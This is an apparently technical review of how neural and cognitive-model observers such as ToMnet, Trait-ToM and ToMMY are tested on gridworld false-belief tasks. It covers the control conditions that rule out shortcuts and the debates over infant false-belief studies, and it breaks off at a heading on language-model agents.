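The results for successor representations were better. ToMnet predicted that an unseen swap would change the actor's path later, which is what happens once the actor discovers its mistake. Together with the next-step results, this rules out the two simplest mistakes, which are ignoring unseen swaps and so predicting no later change, or being egocentric and so predicting an immediate one. But the curves plot sensitivity scores, so they don't show that ToMnet predicted the right detour.

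### Different fields of view and explicit beliefs

ToMnet was next trained on actors with different fields of view. It was not given each actor's field of view, so it had to infer this from the actor's past behaviour. For example, an actor that turns toward an object four cells away probably doesn't have a 3×3 field of view.

ToMnet predicted that actors with a 9×9 window would react to more distant swaps than actors with a 3×3 window would. This is better evidence than the result for 5×5 actors alone, because a single fixed cut-off distance could not produce it, although a cut-off that varied with the actor might.

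In a related experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues limited how much information the character embedding could carry, which forced ToMnet to keep only the most useful facts about each actor. Two of the numbers left in the embedding encoded the field of view and three encoded the preferred object. Blind actors and those with 3×3 windows were easy to tell apart, but the embeddings of actors with 7×7 and 9×9 windows overlapped. They suggest that past behaviour hardly distinguishes these two groups, or that ToMnet gains little by distinguishing them. If ToMnet can't separate the groups, it can't infer whether an actor saw a swap four cells away, so some of the imprecision in its predictions for the mixed group may be unavoidable.

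So far, ToMnet had predicted only behaviour. With the belief head, it also predicted where each actor would report every object to be, using only the actors' behaviour as input during the test. In the examples shown, the predicted belief moved to a new location only when the swap happened in the actor's view. Over many episodes, ToMnet captured the longer range over which actors with 9×9 windows update their beliefs, again with a soft boundary.

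ToMnet predicts beliefs and actions with separate heads, so it can predict both a false belief and the action that follows from it without using the belief prediction to work out the action.

### Training without any swaps

Rabinowitz and colleagues were most surprised by the results from the observer trained on episodes without swaps. On the natural test, its curves were qualitatively identical to those of the ToMnet trained on episodes with swaps.

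This rules out the explanation that ToMnet had memorised how actors behave after a swap. It must have learned something from ordinary episodes that carried over. Plausibly, it learned to disregard objects the actor can't see. Even when nothing moves, an actor often walks past an object just outside its window, and the observer, which sees the whole maze, has to predict that the actor will not turn toward the object. An observer that has learned to do this would also tend to disregard a blue object that has just landed out of the actor's view. The researchers did not test this explanation.

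"Qualitatively identical" leaves room for differences in accuracy that the researchers did not measure.

Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that ToMnet implicitly understands that actors follow their own beliefs about the world, which may be false. They say such a theory of mind can "arise simply by observing competent agents" and don't credit the architecture, which they call very straightforward. They did not compare ToMnet with people, and they note that it worked only in gridworlds, had a full view of them and never had to act on its predictions. Their claim that ToMnet "passes" the Sally-Anne test is fair if a pass means predicting the right pattern, but its persistent errors at long distances show that it had not fully learned what each actor could see.

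### Trait-ToM

ToMnet uses the same prediction network for every actor and supplies the character embedding as an extra input. In their key-door study, Nguyen and colleagues instead tried Trait-ToM, which generates part of the prediction network from the actor's past behaviour.

A separate network, called a hypernetwork, turns the character embedding into the weights W₁ and W₂ and the biases b₁ and b₂ of two layers:

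h = σ(W₁ f(s, e_mental) + b₁)

e_pred = W₂h + b₂

Here s is the current world state, e_mental is the embedding of the current episode, f is a network that extracts features from both, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The result, e_pred, feeds the heads that predict the actor's preference, intention, next action and successor representation.

This design is appealing because an actor's character can multiply other information instead of being added to it. Suppose x is 1 if a swap happened three cells away and 0 if not, and the observer must predict the size of the actor's reaction. The answer might be 0.6x for an actor with a 9×9 window and 0x for one with a 3×3 window. A hypernetwork can produce the coefficient, 0.6 or 0, directly. A single layer that could only add a number for each actor would shift its prediction even when no swap happened. ToMnet has several layers and can also learn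 to multiply its inputs, so Trait-ToM's advantage should be that it learns to do this more easily.

Nguyen and colleagues trained both observers on the same scripted actors and gave them roughly equal numbers of parameters. During training, the actors also announced their current intention, such as finding an object. For actors that search by guessing a location and checking it, Trait-ToM predicted the intention correctly 82.1% of the time and ToMnet 75.9%. Their accuracy in predicting the next action was much closer, at 60.5% and 59.6%. When the observers met one type of actor at a time, as a robot might in practice, Trait-ToM's lead in predicting intentions grew to eight percentage points in one of the two orders tested.

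For the false-belief test, the researchers used successor representations to correlate each observer's sensitivity scores with the actor's. The last two columns give the results of a Steiger test of the difference between the two correlations.

| Actor's field of view | ToMnet's correlation | Trait-ToM's correlation | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 0.929 | 0.936 | 2.12 | 0.034 |
| 5×5 | 0.912 | 0.932 | 6.22 | less than 0.001 |
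| 7×7 | 0.893 | 0.910 | 5.39 | less than 0.001 |
| 9×9 | 0.850 | 0.864 | 3.14 | 0.002 |

The Steiger test suits this comparison because both observers predict the same actors, which makes their correlations depend on each other. Trait-ToM's advantage is statistically significant in every row, but small: its correlations are between 0.007 and 0.020 higher. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, and Trait-ToM's share is between one and four percentage points higher. The critical values in the paper imply about 700 cases per row, enough to make even small differences significant.

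Both observers did worse on actors with larger windows, but they may have understood those actors just as well. Actors with 9×9 windows could see most swaps, so their sensitivity changed little with distance. When the true scores vary less, the same prediction error produces a lower correlation. Correlations also ignore the size of the predicted changes, so Trait-ToM's results support only the claim that it is slightly better than ToMnet at ranking situations by how much a swap matters.

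### Helping an actor that is misled

Nguyen and colleagues also built a machine version of the active-helping test. The actor sees only a 3×3 window of the grid and knows where its preferred door is. As soon as the actor picks up the key, the door moves. An assistant that sees the whole grid can tell the actor what to do at each step or leave it alone. The actor obeys every instruction, but each instruction carries a penalty, so the assistant should help only when the actor needs it.

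In the simpler of two versions, the assistant follows a fixed procedure. The observer predicts the actor's goal and next action, and the assistant calculates the best action for that goal. The assistant steps in if the two actions differ and otherwise does nothing.

The corridor example shows why this requires an understanding of false beliefs. The blue square has jumped to cell 9, and the actor in cell 5 is about to go left, although the best action is to go right. An observer that recognises the false belief predicts a step left, so the assistant sees the mismatch and helps. An egocentric observer predicts a step right, which matches the best action, so the assistant stays silent and the actor walks the wrong way.

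In the paper's text, the assistant then tells the actor the near-optimal action, "right" in this example, but in the pseudo-code it returns the predicted action, "left", which the actor was about to take anyway. The pseudo-code is probably a misprint, since an assistant that followed it would never change an obedient actor's behaviour if its predictions were correct. Anyone who reimplements the test should use the version in the text.

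The second version trains the assistant by reinforcement learning and gives it the observer's predictions of the actor's goal, intention and next action as extra inputs. Nguyen and colleagues ran each assistant six times and reported the results as bar charts. Every assistant raised the actor's success rate, and the trained assistants did better than the fixed procedure. Actors succeeded more often with Trait-ToM's assistants than with ToMnet's. The trained assistant with Trait-ToM also gave less help than the one with ToMnet.

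Success rates alone would be weak evidence of false-belief understanding, because an assistant that knew the goal and announced the best action at every step would guide an obedient actor to the door without considering the actor's beliefs. The stronger evidence is that Trait-ToM's assistant succeeded more often while giving fewer instructions. This advantage may still come partly from Trait-ToM's better predictions of goals and intentions in general, which it also makes when no door has moved. Running the same assistants on episodes without a swap would show how much of the advantage is specific to false beliefs.

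### An observer with a longer memory

In the light-room world, the observer has to remember what it saw in rooms that are now dark. ToMnet compresses each past episode into a single vector and can lose such details. Nguyen and colleagues therefore built ToMMY ("Theory of Mind with MemorY"), which stores the individual moments of an actor's past episodes and looks them up as needed.

To make a prediction, ToMMY selects the ten moments of the current episode that most resemble the present situation. It uses each to search its store for similar past moments, then weights each result. In the false-belief test, the useful moments are the actor's first visit to the key room and its visit to the box room.

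ToMMY's predicted successor representations had lower error scores (JSD) than ToMnet's when the actor returned to the key room. The researchers plot the scores without giving the values. They also show two episodes in which ToMMY put most weight on the key room and the box room and little on the room of distractors in between.

These results show that a better memory helps, but not whether it helps the observer track the actor's false belief. An observer that remembered only the colour of the box would know which key the actor wanted, so its predictions would improve whether or not the keys had moved. An evaluator could compare the observers' errors on matched episodes with and without a swap. If the advantage were larger after a swap, it would be more likely to come from remembering the keys' old positions.

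### Observers modelled on human memory

Before ToMnet, researchers built observers for the false-belief task mostly to explain how children come to pass it. *A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind* describes two Bayesian models by Goodman and colleagues. In the "copy theorist" model, Sally's belief depends only on where the toy is, so the model makes the egocentric error. In the "perspective theorist" model, her belief also depends on whether she could see the toy move, so the model can pass. A neural network by Berthiaume and colleagues learned to predict where an agent would search, but it received as input whether the agent had seen the object move, which ToMnet has to infer.

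Other models used ACT-R, a general computer model of human memory and decision-making. According to *Cognitive Models for Machine Theory of Mind*, an early one by Triona, Masnick and Morris passed the task using rules written by hand for its specific questions. Passing this way shows that the rules are correct, but not that the model could handle a different situation.

Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021), who are not part of the team behind Trait-ToM and ToMMY, built an observer on instance-based learning theory, which explains decisions by what people remember of similar past cases. Each memory, or instance, consists of a situation, an action and its outcome. How easily the model retrieves an instance depends on its activation:

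activation = ln Σ (t − t′)^(−0.5) + noise

where t is the present time and the sum runs over every earlier time t′ at which the model met that instance. An encounter one step ago adds 1 to the sum and an encounter 100 steps ago adds only 0.1, so recent and frequent experiences count most. The model values an action by averaging the outcomes it remembers, weighted by how likely it is to retrieve each one. Nguyen and Gonzalez used standard values for the decay and the noise instead of fitting them to their data.

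They first compared this observer with 198 people, who watched an actor in 20 mazes and then predicted its next step and its goal in six new ones. In simple mazes, the model predicted the next step correctly 55% of the time and the goal 60%. In complex mazes, where a less valuable object lay much closer than the preferred one, its accuracy fell to 34% and 35%. People's accuracy did not differ significantly from the model's, but this does not show that the two match. The model had also learned from 500 episodes, while people had watched only 20.

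The human participants answered questions about false beliefs in two filmed stories, and their scores had no significant correlation with how well they predicted the actor in the mazes. They did not take the gridworld false-belief test, so the study can't show that the model handles false beliefs as people do.

For the false-belief test, Nguyen and Gonzalez used 100 actors of each of three types: actors that moved at random, actors trained by reinforcement learning and actors that ran on the same instance-based model as the observer. The swap happened one to five cells away, and an actor could see it up to a distance of two. The researchers measured the JSD between swap and no-swap runs for where the actor ended up, and compared the actors' scores with those that the observer predicted:

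| Type of actor | Visible swap | Unseen swap |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Significant difference (t = 5.9) | Significant difference (t = 7.8) |
| Reinforcement learning | Significant difference (t = 2.7, p = 0.02) | No significant difference |
| Instance-based | No significant difference (t = 2.1, p = 0.11) | No significant difference |

Nguyen and Gonzalez conclude that the observer predicts false beliefs correctly for both kinds of purposeful actor and does best with actors that work the way it does. The evidence for the second conclusion is weak. A t of 2.1 gives a p-value of 0.11 only if the test has about four degrees of freedom, which means very few data points. With a separate score for each of the 100 actors, the same t would be statistically significant.

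The test was also easier than ToMnet's. The researchers gave the observer the distance to each swap and trained it on how often actors went back to the old location after swaps at various distances. The observer could therefore pass by reproducing a relationship it had already seen. The version of ToMnet that never saw a swap in training had no such help.

Random actors seldom returned to the object's old location because they weren't looking for anything. The observer treated this as a sign that they had seen the swap, and predicted a large reaction that never came. An observer that treats every actor as having a goal can make this mistake, so an evaluator should include some actors without goals.

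### Observers that use the beliefs they predict

ToMnet predicts beliefs and behaviour with separate heads, so its predicted beliefs may be unrelated to its predictions of behaviour. By contrast, the observer that Doering and colleagues trained on simulated pedestrians first estimates what a pedestrian likes and which places the pedestrian thinks are open. It then predicts the destination from only these estimates and the current path. To spot a false belief, the observer compares the pedestrian's long-term habits with recent trips.

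This structure lets the researchers edit a predicted belief and see what changes. They stopped each walk halfway, then changed the observer's estimate to mark the pedestrian's real destination as closed and similar places as open. The observer then consistently gave the real destination a lower probability across episodes. The probability of the similar places rose on average, but not consistently. The predicted beliefs therefore influence the predicted destination, though editing them doesn't always shift the prediction to a similar place.

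When Doering and colleagues retrained the observer without its belief estimates, its accuracy at predicting pedestrians' destinations stayed within one percentage point of the full version's. Removing the estimates of pedestrians' preferences reduced accuracy much more. An observer can also get better at predicting behaviour while getting worse at identifying the false beliefs behind it. The F1 score for false beliefs peaked at 40.4% early in training and had fallen to 33.3% in the final version, which the researchers selected for its accuracy on destinations.

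The structure may still help with unfamiliar beliefs. After seeing the full path, the observer correctly predicted 51.9% of destinations for combinations of false beliefs absent from training. Another version was trained on the same belief and preference labels but could bypass its own estimates when predicting the destination, and it predicted 43.6% correctly. This comparison doesn't show whether the advantage came from the beliefs or the preferences.

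A program can also track beliefs without learning anything. *The Observer-Situation Lattice* (2026) presents a reasoning system that stores a separate set of beliefs for each observer in each situation. It scores 1.0 on the basic Sally-Anne task and 0.95 on a nested-belief task, and answers in under a millisecond. But its developers specify who believes what when they enter each story. The system then has to reason consistently from those records, whereas ToMnet has to discover from behaviour what an actor could have seen.

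### Second-order beliefs

All the gridworld tests above are what psychologists call first-order. Children find second-order questions harder, and *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* attributes their mistakes to a first-order strategy, in which they work out what the second person believes and stop there. The study models how feedback could teach a child to choose a better strategy, in one version by rewarding successful rules and in another by storing the corrected answers as instances.

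*Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) turns Sally-Anne stories into graphs of characters, objects and containers. It trains a small network on first-order questions and tests it on second- and third-order ones. The graphs give the researchers full control over each story, but they also mean that the network doesn't have to interpret movement through a maze.

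Tavella, Manzi and colleagues (2024) propose a gridworld version in *Towards a computational model for higher orders of Theory of Mind*. In their maze, a black actor and a green actor must each reach a subgoal before their final goal. The goal may then move, and the green actor's subgoal lies either inside or outside the black actor's view. The observer has to predict where the black actor thinks the green actor believes the goal is. Tavella and colleagues suggest extending ToMnet to either one network that reads both actors' paths or two networks, with the prediction about the first actor feeding into the prediction about the second. They planned to compare the observer's predictions with people's in the same maze, but had not yet built the observer.

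## Controls that rule out other explanations for a pass

ToMnet correctly predicted that an actor would turn back toward an object that had moved out of the actor's sight. An observer could make that prediction by modeling what the actor believes or by following a much simpler rule. To tell these apart, the evaluator needs cases in which the simple rule leads to a different prediction.

### Distance instead of visibility

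In the subgoal maze, the swaps an actor sees are the ones close to it. ToMnet could therefore have done well by learning a cut-off distance for each kind of actor, without modelling what the actor could see.

Actors whose view screens can block would break the link between distance and sight. The evaluator can then build four kinds of swap:

| | The actor sees the swap | The actor misses the swap |
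|---|---|---|
| Two cells away | Open floor in between | An opaque screen in between |
| Six cells away | A long, open corridor | Around a corner |

Rabinowitz and colleagues tested only close swaps that the actor sees and distant swaps that it misses. Close swaps that it misses and distant swaps that it sees are more informative, because they distinguish an observer that uses what the actor saw from one that relies on distance. Suppose the actor turns back with probability 0.9 if it thinks the object is still in its old place, and 0.05 if it saw the object leave. For a hidden swap two cells away, the correct prediction is 0.9, but an observer that relies on distance predicts 0.05. For a visible swap six cells away, the correct prediction is 0.05, but the same observer predicts 0.9.

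A screen also changes the routes through the maze, which could affect the predictions for reasons unrelated to sight. The cleanest comparison is between a run with an opaque screen and a run with a glass pane in the same cell, since the pane blocks movement just as the screen does but leaves the view open.

The observer needs training that lets it distinguish visibility from distance. If all its training comes from the subgoal maze, distance predicts the actors' reactions as well as visibility does, and an observer that learned the distance rule has made no mistake. Its training should therefore include ordinary episodes in which actors ignore objects behind screens and turn toward objects behind glass. Swaps near screens should appear only in the test.

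### Ignorance instead of false belief

An observer may recognise that the actor missed the object's move and conclude only that the actor doesn't know where the object is. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) point out that children could pass some nonverbal tasks by tracking who knows what, without attributing a false belief.

Barone, Wenzel and colleagues (2022), in *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?*, tested this with 81 children aged about three or four. A toy bear lived in a house with two slides, each leading to a box. When the bear was hungry, it came down the slide to the box where it expected food, and the child held out a sieve to catch it. In every test trial, one person put food in one box and another moved it to the other box. The trials differed in how much of this the bear saw.

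| What the bear saw | Children who looked first toward the box with the food |
|---|---|
| The food going into the first box and then moving | 77% |
| Only the food going into the first box | 43% |
| Neither | 51% |

With only the first two conditions, the experimenters would have found a large difference and could have taken it for an understanding of false belief. But a bear that saw the food go into the first box should look there, while a bear that saw nothing could go either way. The children's first looks didn't differ significantly between these two cases, and neither figure differed significantly from 50%. One would expect this pattern if the children thought that a bear that missed the move didn't know where to go.

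A machine test needs the same third condition, with an actor that never saw the object. If there are four possible locations, an observer that understands beliefs should assign most of the probability to the old location for the misinformed actor and spread it evenly across all four for the ignorant one. An observer that tracks only whether an actor knows the object's location spreads the probability evenly for both.

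Another shortcut, which is harder to catch, is the rule "ignorance leads to mistakes", described in Zimmer's (2025) dissertation, *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*. Under this rule, someone who doesn't know where a thing is will look in the wrong place. As with looking times, the test needs more than two possible locations to expose the rule.

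ToMnet's forced test partly guards against both shortcuts. After a distant swap, ToMnet still predicted that the actor would turn back toward the old cell, about as likely as if nothing had moved. An observer that merely treated the actor as having become uncertain would have given that move a lower probability.

The observer may also attach the belief to the scene rather than the actor. In *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020) had 16-month-olds watch one agent acquire a belief about an object's location, then brought in another agent who had seen none of it. The infants attributed the first agent's belief to the newcomer. An evaluator can run this control in a maze by replacing the actor with a newly arrived one after the swap. If the observer still predicts that the new actor will walk to the old cell, it has probably remembered something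 about the object rather than the actor.

### Fixed answers and missed moves

The true-belief control detects an observer that always names the old location, because an actor that saw the move will go to the new one. A sequence of two moves is more demanding. Suppose the object starts in A, moves to B while the actor watches, and moves to C after the actor leaves. The actor will look in B, but an observer that always names the first location chooses A, and an egocentric one chooses C.

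Southgate's film for two-year-olds used a similar control, as Kampis and colleagues describe. In one condition, the actor saw the puppet put the ball in the left box and then move it to the right box. In the other, she saw only the first placement. In both conditions, the puppet later took the ball away. A child who always looked at the ball's first location would be right only in the second condition, and one who always looked at its last location before removal would be right only in the first.

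The reality and memory questions identify an observer that passes only because it never noticed the move. In a machine test, the evaluator asks the observer where the object is now and where it started, along with its prediction about the actor. Barone's team added a question to their standard task, asking whether the actor had seen the move. An observer that answers this wrongly has misjudged what the actor could see, which may explain its error about the actor's belief.

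For observers that can only predict behaviour, including the original ToMnet, the evaluator can replace the misinformed actor with one that sees the whole maze. If the observer doesn't predict that this actor will walk to the object's new location, it has probably missed the move, and its success with the misinformed actor is little evidence of false-belief reasoning.

### Base rates instead of beliefs

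An observer can also score well by learning which beliefs are common. The observer that Doering and colleagues trained on simulated pedestrians may have done this. Its F1 score for finding the places that a pedestrian wrongly thinks are closed was 33.3% on the validation data used during training and 39.0% on the test data. A program that always answers "closed" scores about 24%.

A more demanding comparison is with a program that knows how often each place is "closed" but nothing about the individual pedestrian. Doering and colleagues list the eight belief configurations they used, which occur equally often. Two places are "closed" in three of the eight configurations, seven places in two, six places in one, and the other nine never. Suppose a program calls the nine most frequently "closed" places closed for every pedestrian. Across the eight configurations it gives 72 "closed" answers,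 of which 20 are right, and it finds 20 of the 26 false beliefs:

F1 = 2 × 20 / (72 + 26) = 40.8%

This program ignores the pedestrians completely, and it does slightly better than the trained observer.

The observer's training may even have pushed it toward the same answers, because its loss weights "closed" beliefs five times as heavily as "open" ones. A network that had learned only the base rates would therefore call a place closed if it was "closed" in more than one sixth of cases, and exactly those nine places meet that threshold. The observer's validation score peaked at 40.4% early in training, very close to what the base rates alone would produce.

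A second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, shows how well the observer ranks "closed" beliefs above "open" ones. The observer scores 0.300, compared with about 0.286 for ranking the places by their base rates.

Doering and colleagues also trained the observer on pedestrians with more false beliefs, and its F1 score rose to 52.4%. They take this as a sign that the scarcity of "closed" beliefs had lowered its earlier score. But having more "closed" beliefs also raises the score of a program that always answers "closed", from 24% to 46%, so the observer's lead over that program shrinks from about 15 points to 6 or 7.

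The best control compares the observer's estimates for the same place between pedestrians who think it is closed and pedestrians who think it is open. The base rate is the same for both groups, so it can't explain a difference. Doering and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind. The differences were mostly in the right direction, but they were close to zero for places that a pedestrian had visited one to three times in training, and they didn't grow steadily with the number of visits. The observer probably detects something about individual pedestrians' beliefs, but much less than its headline scores suggest.

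### Whether the observer uses its belief estimates

An observer may estimate beliefs correctly but not use them to predict behaviour. In the earlier results, removing the belief estimates from the pedestrian observer hardly changed how well it predicted destinations. This doesn't prove that the full version ignores them, because at most five of 24 places are "closed", so a pedestrian's beliefs seldom change where it goes and an observer can predict most walks without them. An evaluator could get a clearer answer by separately scoring the walks in which false beliefs changed the pedestrian's destination.

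Editing a belief estimate tests more directly whether an agent uses it. When Doering and colleagues edited an observer's estimate to mark a pedestrian's real destination as closed, the probability the observer gave that destination fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points for pedestrians it had trained on and 2.4 points for new ones.

In the simulator, pedestrians never walk to a place they think is closed, so the edit should have reduced the observer's prediction to zero. The prediction barely changed. When the researchers edited the estimated preferences instead, the predictions shifted by 13 to 34 points toward the newly preferred kind of place. The observer clearly uses its estimates of pedestrians' preferences, but it uses its estimates of their beliefs only slightly.

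The edits for familiar pedestrians covered 206 walks, but these came from only 15 pedestrians, and walks by the same pedestrian resemble each other, so they are not independent samples. When the researchers averaged the results for each pedestrian before testing the effect, it became borderline for familiar pedestrians (p = 0.052) but remained clear for new ones (p = 0.0006).

The results of two other interventions fit the base-rate explanation. Setting every belief to "open" changed the predicted destinations by a KL divergence of about 0.024, but shuffling the belief estimates changed them by only about 0.002. It seems likely that the shuffle exchanged estimates between episodes. If so, the small change suggests that the estimates were nearly the same for everyone.

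In a stricter test, the researchers gave the simulator the same edited belief and checked which destination it chose. The observer's top choice matched the simulator's in 8% to 9% of cases, compared with about 4% for guessing among 24 places. The original destination's probability rose by 0.1 to 0.2 points after the edit instead of falling. With the denser false beliefs, it fell by about one point.

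Experiments like these show whether a predicted belief changes a predicted action, which ToMnet's separate belief and action heads cannot show. But an effect in the right direction isn't enough. The evaluator should calculate how large the effect ought to be. They should also edit a belief that doesn't matter to the actor, such as whether a place it never visits is closed, and check that the predicted action stays almost the same.

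### Behaviour rules and the dispute in psychology

An observer that passes all these controls might still be following a rule about behaviour, such as "an actor goes to the place where it last had a clear view of the object". This rule connects lines of sight, which the observer can see, with what the actor does, and does not involve the actor's beliefs.

Daniel Povinelli and colleagues raised this objection to experiments on chimpanzees, and Derek Penn and Povinelli developed it in 2007. They argued that an animal that attributes a mental state must first recognise the situation in which others have that state, for example by noticing where they were looking. If recognising the situation is enough to predict the behaviour, the experiment is not evidence that the animal also attributes a mental state. Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman had made a similar point in 2005 about the infants in Onishi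 and Baillargeon's experiment, who might simply have expected people to search where they last saw an object.

One reply to explanations based on behaviour rules is that they need more rules as new results come in. Buttelmann (2014) tested 18-month-olds in a situation the last-seen rule doesn't cover. The infants learned that certain boxes contained blocks. An experimenter then reached for one of these boxes, which now contained a spoon, and the infants chose whether to give her a spoon or a block. Their choice depended on whether she knew about the spoon. A defender of behaviour rules can add another rule, such as "people want what a box usually holds", but the view that infants attribute beliefs can explain both this result and those the last-seen rule covers. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) defend a general explanation of this kind, in which infants expect agents to act consistently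 with their mental states.

Penn and Povinelli's side replies that an observer that attributes beliefs also needs many rules to work out what somebody believes from different situations. Counting explanations therefore doesn't settle which account is simpler.

Some experiments control for rules learned from watching others by varying the observer's own experience. In 2011, Atsushi Senju and colleagues let 18-month-olds try on either an opaque blindfold or a trick one that they could see through. The infants then watched an actor wear a blindfold while a puppet moved an object. Those who had worn the opaque blindfold looked where the actor would wrongly expect the object to be, and the others didn't. Neither group had seen how people behave in such a blindfold, so a rule learned from watching others could not easily explain the difference. Fumihiro Kano and colleagues reported a similar result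 for great apes in 2019, using a barrier instead of a blindfold.

ToMnet can't take this test because it never gets an actor's view of the maze or moves through it. An evaluator would need an observer that also acts. This observer could first explore a maze with an unfamiliar purple pane, which is transparent for some observers and opaque for others. It would then predict what an actor standing behind such a pane will do after a swap, without ever having watched an actor near one.

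If someone only wants to predict where a robot will search, a reliable last-seen rule is as good as an understanding of belief. The rule becomes a problem when the same observer must also handle beliefs about what is inside a box, or beliefs an actor formed from being told something.

Cecilia Heyes went further in 2014 and argued that infants in these experiments may not be responding to anything social. They may look longer at an event because its colours and movements differ from what they remember. In Southgate's film, the ringing phone and the actor's turn may have distracted the children, so they forgot what the puppet did next and looked where they last remembered the ball. Rose Scott and Renée Baillargeon replied that this account doesn't fit the detailed results of the infant studies.

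Heyes's second suggestion applies directly to machines, since an observer with a poor memory may lose track of the swap. The reality question tests for that. Using an actor without memory tests whether the observer predicts the old location for some reason unrelated to belief, because such an actor can't hold an outdated belief about an object out of sight. If the observer has learned from past episodes that the actor has no memory, it shouldn't predict that the actor will deliberately return to the old location.

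### Why copying the infant tests is risky

Rabinowitz's team had ToMnet predict actions partly because experiments with infants and apes had used looking behaviour to study false belief without language. The team said those experiments had demonstrated that infants can implicitly model false beliefs. This claim now looks too confident, particularly for anticipatory looking.

Kampis and colleagues, who included two of the original researchers, showed Southgate's film to 160 two-year-olds in Copenhagen and Budapest. In a practice trial that involved no false belief, only 49 (54%) of the 90 children who met the other inclusion criteria correctly anticipated where the actor would reach. In the false-belief test, 22 of those 49 looked first where the actor should have expected the ball, which is about what guessing would produce.

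This makes the failure hard to interpret, because children who don't anticipate even an ordinary reach can't show whether they understand a false belief. The failure also raises doubts about the original study, which kept only the 20 of 31 children who had looked to the correct side in practice. If all 31 had looked at random, there would still have been about a one in thirteen chance that at least 20 would look to the correct side. Some of the children who were kept may have looked there by chance, without understanding the practice trial.

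Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the effect in either of two experiments, with 48 and 78 children (*The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, 2018). Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave 66 two-year-olds four nonverbal tests and didn't replicate the earlier results for anticipatory looking or for a task based on interaction.

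The largest project, ManyBabies 2, began with the simpler distinction between knowledge and ignorance. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 521 toddlers and 703 adults. They watched an animated film in which one character chases another through a forked tunnel with a box at each exit. The fleeing character hides in one box, then switches to the other. The chaser either watches all this or is out of the room, and then enters the tunnel. The experimenters recorded which exit participants looked at while they waited for the chaser to emerge.

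Adults distinguished between a chaser that knew the hiding place and one that didn't, but toddlers did not do so in the expected way. According to Zimmer, toddlers looked toward the real hiding place in both conditions, and looked there more when the chaser was ignorant. This is possibly because the chaser was away for longer in the ignorance condition, so the two films differed in timing as well as in what the chaser saw. The project therefore doesn't show that toddlers can't tell knowledge from ignorance. The team left testing false belief for a later study.

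Some recent evidence is positive. In Woo (2022), *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, 15-month-olds chose between two agents who had each opened a box for someone who wanted a toy. If the agents hadn't seen the toy move, the toddlers preferred the one who opened the toy's original box, even though the toy was no longer there. The toddlers seemed to judge the agents by their intentions. The study used a different measure from anticipatory looking, so the failures of anticipatory looking don't count directly against its result.

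Infants' looking behaviour is a poor benchmark for machines. A claim that a network "does what two-year-olds do" has little meaning while psychologists disagree about what two-year-olds do. ToMnet's results don't depend on this, because the evaluator compares the network's predictions with what the actors did.

The failed replications also suggest that an evaluator should first check, over many episodes, that the observer predicts ordinary behaviour, since it could pass a single qualifying trial by luck. The evaluator should then compare runs that differ only in what the actor saw. This is easier with software than with film, because the evaluator can keep the actor away for exactly the same number of steps each time.

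### Reference observers

Even in a well-controlled test, an evaluator should report the scores of a few simple programs beside the observer's.

Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, did this in a study of how people judge others' beliefs. Their 100 participants watched a player collect keys to reach a gem and rated statements such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1." The player knew what was in every box, but the participants didn't, so they had to infer it from the player's moves. The researchers then measured how closely several models matched the participants' ratings:

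| Model | How it judges the player's beliefs | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian | Infers goals and beliefs together from the player's moves | 0.86 to 0.92 |
| Omniscient | Knows what is in the boxes and assumes the player does too | 0.64 |
| Non-mentalizing | Uses only how likely each statement was at the start | 0.19 |
| Heuristic | Assumes the player always moves physically closer to its goal | 0.04 to 0.19 |
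| Ignorant | Rates every statement as false | None, since its answers never vary |

The range for the full Bayesian and heuristic models reflects two assumptions about the prior probability of the statements. The omniscient model did fairly well without inferring anything from the player's behaviour, because the player's beliefs were always true. It is the counterpart of an egocentric observer, and would have failed if the player had held false beliefs.

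The most useful reference observers for a false-belief test are an egocentric one, an ignorant one that spreads its prediction evenly, a no-change one that always names the object's first location, and a Bayesian one. The table below gives their error scores (JSD in bits) for a world with four boxes. It also includes an observer that assumes the actor knows where the object is if the actor has seen everything relevant, and otherwise has no idea. The actor assumes that nothing moves while it is away, and considers all four boxes equally likely if it never saw the object.

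| Reference observer | Object stays | Actor sees the move | Actor misses the move | Actor never saw the object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Ignorant | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.41 |
| No-change | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| "Seeing is knowing" | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Bayesian | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The egocentric, ignorant and no-change observers have almost the same average, although they fail in different conditions. The "seeing is knowing" observer has a much better average but fails the only condition with a false belief. Evaluators should therefore report the results for each condition separately.

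The Bayesian observer shows how well anyone could do with the available information, but building it requires a correct model of the actors. This is easy only in simple cases. In an early experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues created actors that moved at random, each with its own fixed probabilities for the five actions. A parameter α controlled how varied each actor's actions were. After N observed steps, of which n were to the left, the best possible prediction for another step to the left is

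P(left) = (n + α) / (N + 5α)

After an actor takes a single step to the left, the optimal predicted probability of another step left is 0.96 when α is 0.01, because such actors nearly always repeat the same action. When α is 3, it is only 0.25. ToMnet's predictions came close to these optimal values, which is stronger evidence than a low error score alone.

With more complicated actors, the Bayesian reference usually involves approximations and may not be an upper limit on accuracy. Doering and colleagues built one that combined each pedestrian's past visits with the assumption that pedestrians take nearly the shortest route. After half of a walk, it predicted the right destination 34.8% of the time, slightly less often than the trained observer (36.3%). After the whole walk, it was right 93.1% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the trained observer. The reference used only a rough estimate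 of the pedestrians' preferences, which matter most early in a walk, but a very good model of their routes, which matter most near the end.

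## Running the test on language-model agents

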